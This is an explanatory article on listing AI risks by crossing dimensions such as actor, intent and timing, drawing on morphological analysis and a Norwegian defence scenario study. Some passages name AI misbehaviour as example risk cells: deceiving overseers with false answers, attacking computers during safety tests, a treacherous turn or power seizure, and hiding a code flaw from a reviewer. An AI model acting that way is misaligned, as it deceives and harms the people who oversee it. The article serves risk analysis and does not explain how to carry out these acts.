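# Generating candidate AI risks by systematically crossing taxonomy dimensions

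## What does it mean to generate AI risks by crossing dimensions?

Crossing dimensions is a method for listing possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI). An analyst picks a few features on which risks differ, such as who causes the harm and whether they meant to, writes down every combination of those features, and then asks what harm would fit each one. The general technique is called morphological analysis. Analysts more often start with harms that people have already described or suffered and sort them under headings.

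A small example crosses three features with two states each: a human or an AI system causes the harm, the harm is intentional or unintentional, and it occurs before or after a developer puts the system into use (deployment). This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) used these three features to sort risks collected from 74 earlier documents. It defines harm as intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the word can apply to an AI system without any claim about its inner life.

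Familiar examples fill some of the eight places. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, gives two: a hacker who uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, and an AI system that gives its human overseers convincing answers it knows to be wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

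| Who causes the harm | Intent | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Intentional | ? | Hacker attacks infrastructure with AI |
| Human | Unintentional | ? | ? |
| AI | Intentional | ? | AI system knowingly gives false answers |
| AI | Unintentional | ? | Self-driving car misreads the road |

All three examples fall in the right-hand column, as do most published risks. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded, 62 percent occur after deployment and 13 percent before it. The left-hand column therefore takes more thought to fill. A person could deliberately do harm through an unreleased system by, for example, planting a hidden weakness in the training data as an employee. An AI system could knowingly do harm before release by attacking outside computers during a safety test. Security specialists would think of the first risk without a table, but someone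 working from news stories about chatbots might not.

### The basic terms

A dimension, called a "parameter" in the morphological literature, is a feature on which risks differ, such as intent or timing. A value is one of the states a dimension can take, such as "intentional". A cell combines one value from each dimension, and the field is the set of all cells. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2013) describes everyday objects by five colours, five textures and three sizes, which gives a field of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 cells. One of these cells is "red, rough, large".

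A scenario is a concrete sequence of events that leads to harm, and many scenarios can fit the same cell. The hacker in the table could attack a power grid or a water company, alone or for a government, and all of these scenarios would belong to one cell. Defence planners make much the same distinction. In *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, Johansen treats "strategic attack" on Norway as a generic class for which planners can write any number of specific cases that differ in scope, direction of advance and timing.

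The eight-cell table is a typology, a classification whose categories come from dimensions chosen before anyone looks at cases. Strictly speaking, a taxonomy is built from observed cases. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, illustrate the difference with examples from other industries. Aviation safety managers use a typology that divides the causes of human error into unsafe actions by individuals and hidden conditions in the system around them. Biological laboratories use a taxonomy that groups viruses by genome, structure and strategy of replication. In practice the two blend, and AI researchers often call any classification of risks a taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues, for example, call their own three features a taxonomy.

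The distinction matters because only a typology makes room in advance for things nobody has seen. *Putting Typologies to Work* (Collier, LaPorte and Seawright, 2012) describes how political scientists build one by cross-tabulating two or more variables. Each type takes its meaning from its row and column, so a cell can have a clear meaning even if no known case fits it. In the sociologist Kenneth Bailey's definition, reproduced in Open Measure's *Conceptual Classification (Dictionary Entry)*, the cells likewise stand for "type concepts rather than empirical cases". For example, "deliberate harm by an AI system before deployment" is a well-formed category whether or not such harm has ever occurred.

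### Accident, misuse and structural risk

The usual division of catastrophic AI risk is much coarser than the set of cells produced by crossing dimensions. It has three categories, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out in 2019, when most discussion recognised only the first two.

Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking video to disrupt politics. Accident risk comes from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Structural risk arises when AI changes the environment and incentives in which people act, which can lead to harm even if the technology works as designed and nobody abuses it. A leading example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second might fear that it could no longer strike back,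 and so escalate first in a crisis. This could happen even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accident and structural risks by asking what would happen if a single agent behaved differently. Removing a malicious person's motive or access could prevent a misuse, and a more careful engineer could prevent an accident, but changing one agent's behavior would leave a structural risk about the same.

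Later authors have classified the risks differently. Shah and colleagues split accidents into "misalignment", where the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and "mistakes", where it does not know it is causing harm. They acknowledge that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and acknowledges that many real risks combine several causes.

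The division of AI risks into misuse, accident and structural risk mixes two dimensions. Misuse and accident differ in human intent, while structural risk depends on whether a change in any one agent would remove the harm. Crossing these dimensions gives four cells, but only three have names in the usual list. The fourth contains harms that somebody wants but that would persist without that person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention such harms only in a parenthesis, where they say that crisis escalation or the erosion of privacy could also be malicious.

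Actual events can be even harder to classify. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would have made the crash an ordinary accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The harm was unintended, but it resulted from a deliberate choice made under commercial pressure.

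### Why generate risks at all?

People who list AI risks from memory or past incidents will mostly repeat what they already know, and there is some evidence of how much such lists leave out. Slattery and colleagues distinguish 24 kinds of AI harm. The documents they reviewed covered 8 of these on average, and the most thorough covered 20.

Company disclosures have similar gaps. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 recorded AI incidents with the risk factors that the companies involved had listed in their filings to the US securities regulator. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing either. This is only indirect evidence that companies failed to imagine these risks, because the filings exist to warn investors, and a company may know about a harm to outsiders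 that it has no duty to report.

Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from fields such as finance, aviation and nuclear power, and asked how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks) could use them. Typologies and taxonomies are among the techniques they recommend most strongly, partly because a structured scheme can reveal a company's blind spots. They prefer typologies for catastrophes, because a taxonomy needs data and no data on AI catastrophes exist. Taxonomies suit the sources of risk, for which some data exist.

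Koessler and Schuett also demonstrate the technique, using an earlier typology of global catastrophes by Avin and colleagues (2018). The typology has three dimensions: which critical system breaks down, how the damage spreads, and why prevention or mitigation fails. Avin and colleagues mentioned AI only as a weapon. Koessler and Schuett combined "food chains" with "cognitive biases" to get a scenario in which the food supply comes to depend entirely on AI systems, because people overestimate their accuracy, and then collapses. The example shows that recombining existing values can produce an AI risk missing from the original discussion, though a good brainstorming session might also have found it. Their review surveys practice and does not test one technique against another.

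They suggest that AI companies could develop typologies for risks "at the intersection of accident and misuse", but they don't propose dimensions or name a risk that belongs there. They also note that typologies take a lot of time to build and are rarely comprehensive, so they advise companies to maintain at least two complementary ones for catastrophic risks.

### Zwicky's box

The method of crossing dimensions dates from the 1940s, when Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed it to "derive all the solutions of any given problem". He set the dimensions of a problem against each other in what he called a morphological box. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes his early uses of the method, including a 1962 study that crossed six dimensions to obtain 576 theoretically possible propulsion systems.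 From 1995, Tom Ritchey and the Swedish Defence Research Agency developed computer support for the method, which lets analysts remove combinations with contradictory values and explore the rest. Ritchey has since used it in more than 100 projects he directed, on subjects from policy to organisational planning.

Zwicky's ambition to cover everything also creates a problem, because the size of a field is the product of the number of values in each dimension. Slattery and colleagues give each of their three dimensions a third value, "other", for unclear or mixed cases, which takes the field from 8 cells to 27. Crossing the original 8 cells with three levels of autonomy and four scales of harm would make 96. When Ritchey's agency studied the future of Sweden's bomb shelters, ten dimensions produced more than 500,000 combinations, far too many to examine by hand.

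Crossing dimensions can also leave cells empty. Koessler and Schuett reproduce a typology by Google DeepMind researchers that crosses three technical sources of misalignment with two paths to catastrophe, and two of its six cells contain only a question mark. An empty cell could mean that the combination is impossible, that it is possible but has not happened, or that nobody has thought about it. In a table of incidents, it could also mean that the harm occurred but went unrecorded. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents in their study, so the public record depends heavily on what outsiders can see. Outsiders see least before deployment, when a system is still inside the company building it.

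A cell may not deserve much attention even if someone can think of a risk that fits it, because the same cell can contain both serious and minor risks. For example, the cell for unintentional harm caused by a human before deployment includes a researcher leaving an unreleased model with dangerous capabilities on an unsecured server, where criminals find it. It also includes a researcher mislabeling a batch of training data, noticing the next morning and losing a day's work. Decisions about what to study therefore have to be based on the particular scenario, including how likely it is and how much damage it would do.

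## How does morphological analysis get from a question to a short list?

Morphological analysis shortens the list by looking for pairs of values that cannot occur together and deleting every cell that contains one. This consistency check is the fourth of Zwicky's five steps, which Johansen gives as follows:

1. State the problem as exactly as possible, even if its boundaries stay somewhat unclear.
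2. Break it into dimensions, and give each one a set of values that covers every possibility without overlap.
3. Build the field.
4. Remove the inconsistent cells.
5. Survey what remains and select the best cells for practical use.

The last step suits engineers, who treat each cell as a possible design and want to find a good one. A list of threats has no best cell, so Johansen ends by grouping the remaining cells into scenario classes.

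In practice, analysts repeat these steps several times. In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) calls the consistency check a "garbage detector" because the first attempt usually exposes values that are too vague, too detailed or too coarse, which the group then has to rewrite. For example, the group can merge "large" and "very large" if they get the same verdict against every other value.

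### Why analysts check pairs

Written as a formula, the size of a field whose n dimensions have v₁, v₂, …, vₙ values is:

cells = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

To count the value pairs, take every two dimensions, multiply their numbers of values, and add up the results:

pairs = (v₁ × v₂) + (v₁ × v₃) + … + (vₙ₋₁ × vₙ)

Three dimensions with 2, 3 and 4 values, for instance, have 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 cells and (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) + (3 × 4) = 26 pairs. A new dimension multiplies the cells but only adds to the pairs, so in large fields the cells far outnumber the pairs. Ritchey gives the figures for dimensions with four values each:

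| Dimensions | Value pairs | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 4 | 96 | 256 |
| 6 | 240 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 448 | 65,536 |

Six dimensions can be paired in 15 ways, and each pairing has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 240. At one minute per judgement, an analyst could judge all the pairs of values in four hours, while judging all the cells would take 68 hours.

Checking pairs instead of cells saves no work in a small field. Crossing who causes a harm, whether they meant to and when it occurs gives 8 cells but 12 pairs, so reading the cells is quicker. Adding three levels of autonomy and four scales of harm brings the field to 96 cells and 66 pairs, and checking pairs starts to save work.

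Striking out a pair removes every cell that contains it. In the field with six dimensions, a pair fixes two dimensions and leaves four free, so one strike removes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 cells. Johansen notes that the check often removes more than 90 percent of a field, and Ritchey finds that between 1 and 10 percent of the cells usually survive. In fields about the distant future, a large share of the cells often survives because analysts can confidently rule out very little. The same may well be true of fields of AI risks.

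### What makes two values inconsistent

Some pairs are logically inconsistent, meaning that the concepts contradict each other. In the Swedish study of bomb shelters, one dimension was where to build and another was the aim of the policy. The group struck out the pair "only largest cities" and "all get same shelter quality", which contradict each other whatever the facts about Sweden. Ritchey thinks such contradictions are worth finding, because these two dimensions came from a feasibility study and a government programme, and the contradiction between them was a real conflict in Swedish policy.

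More often the inconsistency is empirical, meaning the pair makes sense but conflicts with what people know about the world. A Japanese study of disaster planning crossed types of hazard with ways of reducing risk and ruled out preventing earthquakes, though building codes can still limit earthquake damage. Such judgments depend on current technology and can go out of date.

Ritchey and Johansen also count a pair as empirically inconsistent if it is possible but highly improbable, although the check is supposed to concern only what is possible. Yet Johansen maintains that a scenario should be included because it might happen, whether or not it is likely. Both standards exclude earthquake prevention, but only the first might exclude a war that most experts consider very unlikely.

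Ritchey also allows normative exclusions, for values that could occur together but should not. Some are practical. For example, Swedish fire chiefs agreed that the authorities could supply specialised equipment to almost every rescue service, but thought it bad policy to do so without proper training. Others are ethical, such as the purposes for which a school may assess its pupils' moral values. Normative exclusions help people choose among policies. Johansen uses only logical and empirical exclusions, which is the right choice for a list of threats, because excluding everything that people should not do would remove most kinds of misuse.

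Zwicky, who worked by hand, marked each pair as either possible or impossible. Ritchey's software adds a middle mark for pairs that are possible but unlikely, so that analysts can still consider them.

### Johansen's study of threats to Norway

Johansen first carried out the study in 2006 at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), to give the country's Chief of Defence a set of scenarios for long-term planning. The task was to describe the security challenges Norway might face, mainly from abroad. A small group of experts asked who could pose a challenge, what they might want, how they might go about it and what resources they would need. This gave four dimensions: actor, goal, method and means.

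The group chose the values by fixing the two extremes of each dimension and then filling in the middle. The actors, for example, range from a state to a single individual, with networks and businesses in between.

| Actor | Goal | Method | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Regime change | Military control of the whole territory | Large-scale military force |
| Network | Political concessions | Military control of part of the territory | Limited military force |
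| Business enterprise | Military exercise or intelligence gathering | Denying access to an area | Large-scale non-military force |
| Individual(s) | Economic gain | Symbolic use of force | Limited non-military force |
| | | Peacetime operations | Economic sanctions |
| | | Attack on infrastructure or population | Other means |
| | | Economic force | |
| | | Criminality | |

The field has 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 cells. It has 16 + 32 + 24 + 32 + 24 + 48 = 176 value pairs, of which the group struck out 119, or about two-thirds. Only 12 cells survived, fewer than 2 percent of the field. Johansen then sorted them into six scenario classes:

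| Scenario class | Cells | What the cells describe |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | A state uses large-scale military force to control part of Norway and win political concessions |
| Limited attack | 3 | A state seeks concessions with limited military force, by controlling part of Norway, denying access to an area, or attacking infrastructure or people |
| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | A state seeks concessions through a show of force or economic sanctions |
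| Terrorist attack | 3 | A network or individual attacks infrastructure or people to win concessions |
| Criminality | 2 | A business or individual breaks the law for economic gain |
| Military peacetime operations | 1 | A state exercises its forces or gathers intelligence |

The classes depend on the purpose of the study, not on a formula. Johansen separates strategic attack from limited attack, even though the strategic attack cell differs from one of the limited attack cells only in its means, and groups together two of the terrorism cells that differ in both actor and means. Defence planners need to know what tasks the armed forces would face, and a large-scale attack would require the armed forces to receive allied reinforcements.

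Consistency is a weaker test than plausibility. A cell survives if the experts find no contradiction in it, even if no one has explained how such an attack could come about.

### How a full invasion dropped out

One of the 119 exclusions was the pair "state" and "military control of the whole territory". The pair is logically possible, and Germany occupied Norway in the Second World War. Johansen asked which real state might have both the motive and the capacity to take such control, and found only Russia. An invasion would require a large, slow build-up of forces, which would give Norway and NATO time to set up a defence, so Johansen judged it beyond Russia's capacity for the foreseeable future.

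The pair occurs in only 4 × 6 = 24 cells, but excluding it helped eliminate every cell containing "regime change", which is 4 × 8 × 6 = 192 cells, or a quarter of the field. The experts held that an attacker could impose a new regime only by controlling the whole country. Once they ruled this out for Russia, no actor was left that could do it. Other exclusions would have removed most of these cells anyway, since a business enterprise, for example, would not overthrow the Norwegian government. The gravest threat on the final list is therefore the seizure of part of Norway.

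Among later events, Russia's attack on Georgia in August 2008 matched the field's "strategic attack" class, and the terrorist attacks in Norway on 22 July 2011 matched one of its terrorism cells. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 did not fit, because at first nobody could tell who was behind the operation, what they wanted, or whether the armed men were regular soldiers. The problem lay in the dimensions and values, so changing the exclusions could not have fixed it.

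FFI reviewed the scenarios in 2014 and 2018. *Scenarioklasser for forsvarsplanlegging* ("Scenario classes for defence planning"; Johansen, 2022) then rebuilt the field with 2 actors, 3 goals, 9 methods and 6 means, which gives 324 cells and 135 pairs. A fifth dimension for whether an operation is open or covert would have doubled the field to 648 cells, and Johansen decided the extra information was not worth the complexity. The field instead covers covert operations through a value for irregular forces.

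This time the check removed 63 pairs, fewer than half, and left 32 cells in nine classes. The new classes include unconventional warfare, influence operations and "economic positioning", in which a state or company makes another country dependent on it to exploit that dependence later.

A full invasion was still excluded, but on the clearer premises that Norway remains in NATO and that NATO remains stronger than Russia in conventional forces. Johansen adds that a full invasion would again be a relevant threat if the alliance dissolved or existed in name only.

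The report came out on 20 January 2022, five weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March, Johansen (2022), in *Hva trenger vi scenarioer til og hvilke scenarioer trenger vi?* ("What do we need scenarios for, and which ones do we need?"), acknowledged that Russia's stated aim was regime change, if necessary by taking control of the whole country. Johansen still left this scenario out for Norway, but for a different reason. NATO would be involved from the build-up onward, and Norway's protection against such an attack depends more on its membership of the alliance than on the make-up of its own forces. The scenario therefore belongs mainly in NATO's planning.

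This argument is about what is useful to Norwegian planners, whereas the earlier one was about what Russia could do. Both may be sound, but they produce the same cross in the matrix, and someone who saw only the cross might conclude that the invasion was impossible. FFI revised its whole scenario portfolio in 2022 and 2023, according to its *Forsvarsanalysen 2024* (2024), which also warns that the war in Ukraine has increased the threat from limited attacks, hybrid methods and nuclear weapons.

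### Three values that cannot all be true

A check on pairs can miss a contradiction that involves three values. Suppose an analyst of disinformation crosses who writes the messages, how long the campaign lasts and how many messages it produces. One cell combines "one person writing by hand", "one day" and "a million individually written messages", which is impossible if a person can write only 100 messages a day.

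- One person can write a million messages, given 10,000 days, or about 27 years.
- One person can run a campaign that lasts a single day.
- A million messages can appear in one day, if 10,000 people write them.

Each pair is possible, but one person cannot write a million messages by hand in a day. The analyst cannot solve this by striking out a pair, because that would also delete a possible cell, such as the 27-year campaign.

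Johansen's 2022 report warns of this problem and concludes that someone has to review each surviving cell as a whole. Reviewing 32 cells is not much work.

### One wrong exclusion

A mistaken exclusion does more damage. Suppose an analyst working with the 96-cell field of AI risks assumes that an AI system cannot do harm before deployment because it has no contact with the outside world, and so excludes the pair "AI" and "before deployment". Intent, autonomy and scale can still vary, so this removes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 cells, a quarter of the field. One of those cells covers an AI system that attacks outside computers during a safety test. An analyst reading the cells one at a time might start with the same assumption, but would have 24 chances to notice that it was wrong.

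A wrongly deleted cell is also harder to notice than an impossible cell that was kept. Someone who tries to write a scenario for an impossible cell will probably see the problem, but nobody tries to write scenarios for deleted cells. An analyst looking for overlooked risks should therefore keep a pair unless there is a firm reason to exclude it, and accept a longer list.

### Varying the contested judgements

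Johansen's remedy is sensitivity analysis: change the verdicts that people might dispute and see how the list of survivors changes. The article recommends this in a footnote without carrying it out, but the matrix in the 2022 report contains everything needed to try it. Reversing some of its judgements gives these results:

| Judgement after the change | Cells that return |
|---|---|
| A state could control the whole of Norway | 1 |
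| An influence campaign could bring about regime change | 0 |
| A non-state actor could force a change of policy | 1 |
| An organised civilian force could be used to force a change of policy | 4 |
| Both of the previous two | 7 |

The judgement about Russia keeps out only one cell, in which a state uses large-scale force to control the whole country and change its regime. That cell would be the most serious in the field, so the number of cells that return when an exclusion is dropped is a poor measure of how much the exclusion matters.

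The zero in the second row is misleading. Johansen considered whether threats, economic pressure or propaganda could bring to power a government willing to give up Norway's independence. The report calls this far-fetched but not clearly impossible, and leaves it out because it depends on domestic politics that the model does not cover. Allowing the pair would change nothing, because the matrix also rules out regime change by any means except large-scale military force. That exclusion follows from the assumption being tested, that regime change requires control of the whole country.

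Ritchey warns against this kind of double exclusion. If two dimensions affect each other only through a third, analysts should not also mark them as directly incompatible, because the extra crosses can block cells that would otherwise be possible. They should first ask whether each pair of dimensions is directly connected. Ritchey adds that it is unusual for every dimension in a field to constrain every other one directly, and that beginners often produce such fields by looking for incompatibilities everywhere. In Johansen's 2022 matrix, every pair of dimensions has at least one cross.

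The last three rows of the table show that judgements can also interact. Two of the changes restore one cell and four cells when made separately, but seven when made together. One of the two extra cells describes a non-state actor who attacks civilians to force a change of policy. Johansen had classified the attacks of 22 July 2011, whose perpetrator wanted to stop immigration from Muslim countries, in this way. The new matrix blocks that combination twice, so reversing either judgement alone does not restore it. The new field still covers such an attack under the broad goal of "other gain", so little is lost here. In another field, though, an analyst who varied one judgement at a time could miss a threat altogether.

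It is therefore better to vary the contested judgements in combination. Ten such judgements give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the matrix, too many to work through by hand but easy for a computer. FFI already uses a spreadsheet to generate the surviving cells from the crosses. As an alternative, Johansen mentions the Battelle approach, which rates the consistency of each pair on a five-point scale. An analyst could then start with a strict cut-off, relax it step by step and see which cells appear.

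All of this depends on knowing why each pair was struck out. Ritchey tells groups to write down their reasons during the check, because they will soon forget them and clients will ask. According to Johansen, recorded exclusions also show which scenarios to add if a premise later fails. For AI risks, the record should also include a date, since a judgement about what AI systems cannot do may not hold for long.

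## Which dimensions describe AI risks, and what makes a dimension usable?

A consistency check can only remove cells, and no later step will produce a risk that the dimensions cannot describe. Russia's seizure of Crimea, for example, matched nothing in the Norwegian planners' field because their dimensions could not describe it. Researchers have proposed several sets of dimensions for AI risks, but they disagree about which features to use, how finely to divide them and whether to cross them at all.

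### Four grids

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by crossing the cause with the stage at which it happens. Slattery and colleagues derived their three features from this grid. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) covers only catastrophes that would end civilisation or wipe out humanity, and crosses the power of the AI system with the kind of agent behind the catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six much-discussed risks using seven dimensions, so that each feature of a risk would point to ways of managing it.

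| Scheme | Dimensions, with number of values | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Timing (2), cause (4) | 8 |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Power of the AI (3, or 8 in detail), agency (5, or 10 in detail) | 15, or 80 in detail |
| Slattery and colleagues | Entity (3), intent (3), timing (3) | 27, or 8 without "other" |
| Chin | Entity (3) and six dimensions with 2 values each | 192 |

Yampolskiy's four causes are people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, the system's environment, and the system itself. In one mundane cell, a programmer, a tester or even a janitor sabotages the software before release. After release, a hacker could reverse a sign in the system's goal, so that an AI built to cure cancer tries to maximise the number of cases. The environment column has stranger examples, including a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware and an AI program that scientists extract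 from an alien signal.

Turchin and Denkenberger divide AI by power into narrow AI, which does well only in particular domains; young AI, which is slightly above human level; and mature AI, which has already taken over the Earth. Agency can lie with a human, the AI system, the two in relation to each other, many agents at once, or no agent. Power tends to grow with time, so it indicates how long people have to prepare. Agency indicates whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. Their table gives examples for about a third of the 80 detailed cells.

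Chin's seven dimensions need a little more explanation:

- **Intent:** intentional or unintentional.
- **Competency:** the AI does harm by succeeding at something, or by failing at it.
- **Entity:** humans, AI, or a combination.
- **Polarity:** a single agent, or several that interact.
- **Linearity:** a direct chain of causes, or feedback loops and cascades.
- **Reach:** the harm stays mostly with those involved, or spills over to third parties.
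- **Order:** a direct effect of AI, or a consequence of some earlier effect.

These dimensions give 3 × 2⁶ = 192 cells. The use of AI to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons occupies one cell. Environmental damage from data centres occupies 12, because Chin marks its competency, entity and polarity as "variable". Chin's six risks cover 31 cells in total. Chin was characterising known risks and had no reason to explore the other 161 cells, but someone looking for new risks might start there.

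### What a usable dimension needs

Zwicky's second step requires values that cover every possibility without overlap. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development*, a paper on building classifications in information systems, includes the same two requirements in its definition of a taxonomy. They are easy to miss. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, sorts risks by severity as well as by cause. Its lowest level covers harms to individuals and communities, up to hundreds of thousands of people, and its catastrophic level starts at about a tenth of the world's population. Taken literally, these thresholds leave out a harm to fifty million people, although the same passage also describes catastrophes as affecting "millions to billions", which would include it.

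Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems in the grid could go in several cells, partly because a malicious designer can deliberately build in any flaw that might also arise by mistake. He places each problem in the cell where it seems most likely to occur.

For generating risks, a gap between categories is worse than an overlap, because an analyst can delete duplicates later. Similarly, wrongly excluding a cell is worse than leaving in an impossible one. For counting incidents, overlaps are the bigger concern, because double entries would make the count wrong.

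Dimensions should also be independent, meaning that choosing a value on one leaves the others open. They can still be correlated. For example, deliberate harm may come from people more often than from AI systems, as long as both combinations make sense. The detailed version of Turchin and Denkenberger's grid breaks this rule. One of its levels of power is the "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI rebels against its creators. That level already implies that the AI is an agent, so most of the columns for human agency add nothing. Dependent dimensions add combinations to the field without adding new risks, and the consistency check then has to remove them.

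Finally, the values of a dimension should differ in ways that affect what somebody would do. In *TASRA*, a classification of risks to whole societies, Critch and Russell (2023) give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which covers every case without overlap but is useless. They think a classification is worthwhile if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Chin's intent dimension suggests interventions. Checking who a company's customers are can help against deliberate misuse, while unintentional harm calls for studying the causes of past failures.

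A dimension is usable only if its definitions are precise enough for two people to classify a risk the same way. Chin classes biological attacks, and even an AI takeover that ends in extinction, as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved. Most victims of a pandemic have no part in the attack that started it, so another analyst could easily pick the opposite value. Chin also classifies the gradual loss of human control differently in two places. The discussion of that risk gives its competency and order as "variable", but the summary table gives them as "competent" and "first-order".

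Each extra dimension also multiplies the number of cells. Chin mentions an earlier taxonomy with eleven dimensions of harm, including severity, reversibility and timeframe. Even if each had only two values, crossing them would produce 2¹¹ = 2,048 cells.

### A sequence of questions instead of a grid

Critch and Russell avoid this multiplication by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. They borrow the principle from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start with a failure and branch through the conditions that could lead to it. As long as each question has only two possible answers, every case falls into one of the resulting categories.

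Each question applies only if the answer to the previous one was yes. Crossing all five questions instead would give 2⁵ = 32 cells, and the last column shows how many of those cells each type would take up.

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no | Cells in a full grid |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | 16 |
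| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | 8 |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | 4 |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | Willful indifference | 2 |
| Did they act for a state? | Criminal weaponization | 1 |

A yes to the last question gives the sixth type, state weaponization, and accounts for the remaining cell.

Many of the merged cells did not need to be separate, such as the contradictory case of creators who intend harm but expect none, which the sequence leaves out. But merging also removes some real distinctions. The tree separates states from criminals only when they intend harm, so a government's well-intentioned welfare algorithm and a company's badly designed email assistant both count as "worse than expected". The diffuse type covers half of the full grid, including cases in which many unconnected groups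 each build something harmful on purpose.

Critch and Russell fault Yampolskiy's grid for assuming that the creators of an AI system share one intention, when several systems built for different purposes may cause the harm together. The first question in their tree addresses this case, and they describe the diffuse type as a hedge against gaps in the other five. The tree is therefore better than the grids at ensuring that every risk has a place, but it gives an analyst only six prompts. An analyst looking for unfamiliar combinations needs the grid cells that the tree merges.

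### How coders revised three dimensions

Slattery and colleagues give the most detailed record of dimensions in use. They started with Yampolskiy's grid because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, and its categories were defined well enough to apply. They then changed their dimensions repeatedly while coding risks from published documents.

They first split "cause" into two dimensions. The first was whether the cause was internal to the AI system, external, both or unclear. The second was whether the harm was intentional, unintentional, both, environmental or unclear. With four values for timing, this made 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 cells, of which Yampolskiy's eight pathways filled only 8.

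Making intent a separate dimension distinguishes risks that Yampolskiy's original grid put in the same cell. His last cell, for systems that become dangerous by themselves after deployment, contains both an AI that behaves well for years while waiting to seize power and IBM's Watson, a question-answering program that learned to swear from bad data.

Three members of the team then tried out the new version and ran into trouble:

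- "Cause" was too broad, because it seemed to include intent and timing as well. They replaced it with "actor", whose main values were human and AI.
- "Environmental" was in the wrong dimension. Coders had used it only to record that nobody had acted, and every such case could also count as unintentional. They moved it from intent to actor.
- "Unclear" was easy to confuse with "unintentional", so they changed it to "ambiguous".

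After a second round of coding, the team cut every dimension to two main values and "other", because most risks that were clearly described fitted one of the two. That left 27 cells. Four experts and prospective users then reviewed the result, and one objected that "actor" blurs the line between AI agents and AI tools, since people use guns to kill but don't call a gun an actor. The team changed the word to "entity" and rewrote its circular definitions of intent.

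The first two changes made the dimensions more independent of each other, and they came from people who had applied the scheme to hundreds of real descriptions. Their experience is better evidence than an argument about which dimensions look natural. It is weaker evidence that the final version works for others, because only one person coded each risk and the team has not formally tested whether outsiders would agree with the coding.

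Between 20 and 30 percent of the coded risks were classified as "other" on each dimension, partly because the original documents were vague. An analyst generating new risks can avoid that vagueness. But "other" also covers risks that humans and AI systems cause together and risks that span both stages, so a field without it needs another way to record them.

### Five dimensions and their definitions

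The 96 cells of AI risks come from crossing five dimensions: actor, intent, autonomy, scale and timing. The definitions below draw on existing schemes and try to keep the dimensions from overlapping.

| Dimension | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whose decision or action causes the harm? | Human; AI |
| Intent | Did that actor expect the harm as a result of pursuing its goal? | Intentional; unintentional |
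| Autonomy | How much does the AI system do without a person's approval? | A person approves each action; a person supervises and can step in; the AI acts alone |
| Scale | How widely does the harm spread? | Individuals; a community or organisation; a country; the world |
| Timing | Does the harmful decision or action come before or after deployment? | Before; after |

### Actor and autonomy

Naming a single actor is difficult because most accidents have several causes. Turchin and Denkenberger advise looking for the main contributor, but their treatment of the fatal Uber crash shows how hard that is to identify. They first cite the crash as an example of human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road. They later say the software's ability to recognise pedestrians is what needs improving. The engineers who had switched off the emergency brake could also be considered the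 main contributor.

An analyst generating risks doesn't have to settle such disputes. They can put one version of the crash in the human cell and another in the AI cell, and the two versions suggest different precautions.

Autonomy overlaps with actor if the two are defined carelessly. Chin treats autonomy as a spectrum within the entity dimension, with humans at one end, AI at the other and combinations between them. A system's autonomy can differ from its responsibility for harm, although the spectrum seems natural because a more autonomous system looks more responsible. If a criminal releases a computer worm that chooses its own targets, the criminal decided to do harm, even though the AI acts alone from then on. If a coding assistant deliberately hides a flaw in a program that an engineer reads and approves line by line, the AI caused the harm with almost no autonomy. Chin's spectrum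 would class both cases as "combinations", even though stopping the worm means limiting what a released program can reach and stopping the assistant means improving the review.

Separating the two dimensions also answers most of the objection about guns. "Actor" records where the harmful decision came from, and "autonomy" records whether the system acted more like a tool or an agent.

### The intent of an AI system, and of everyone else

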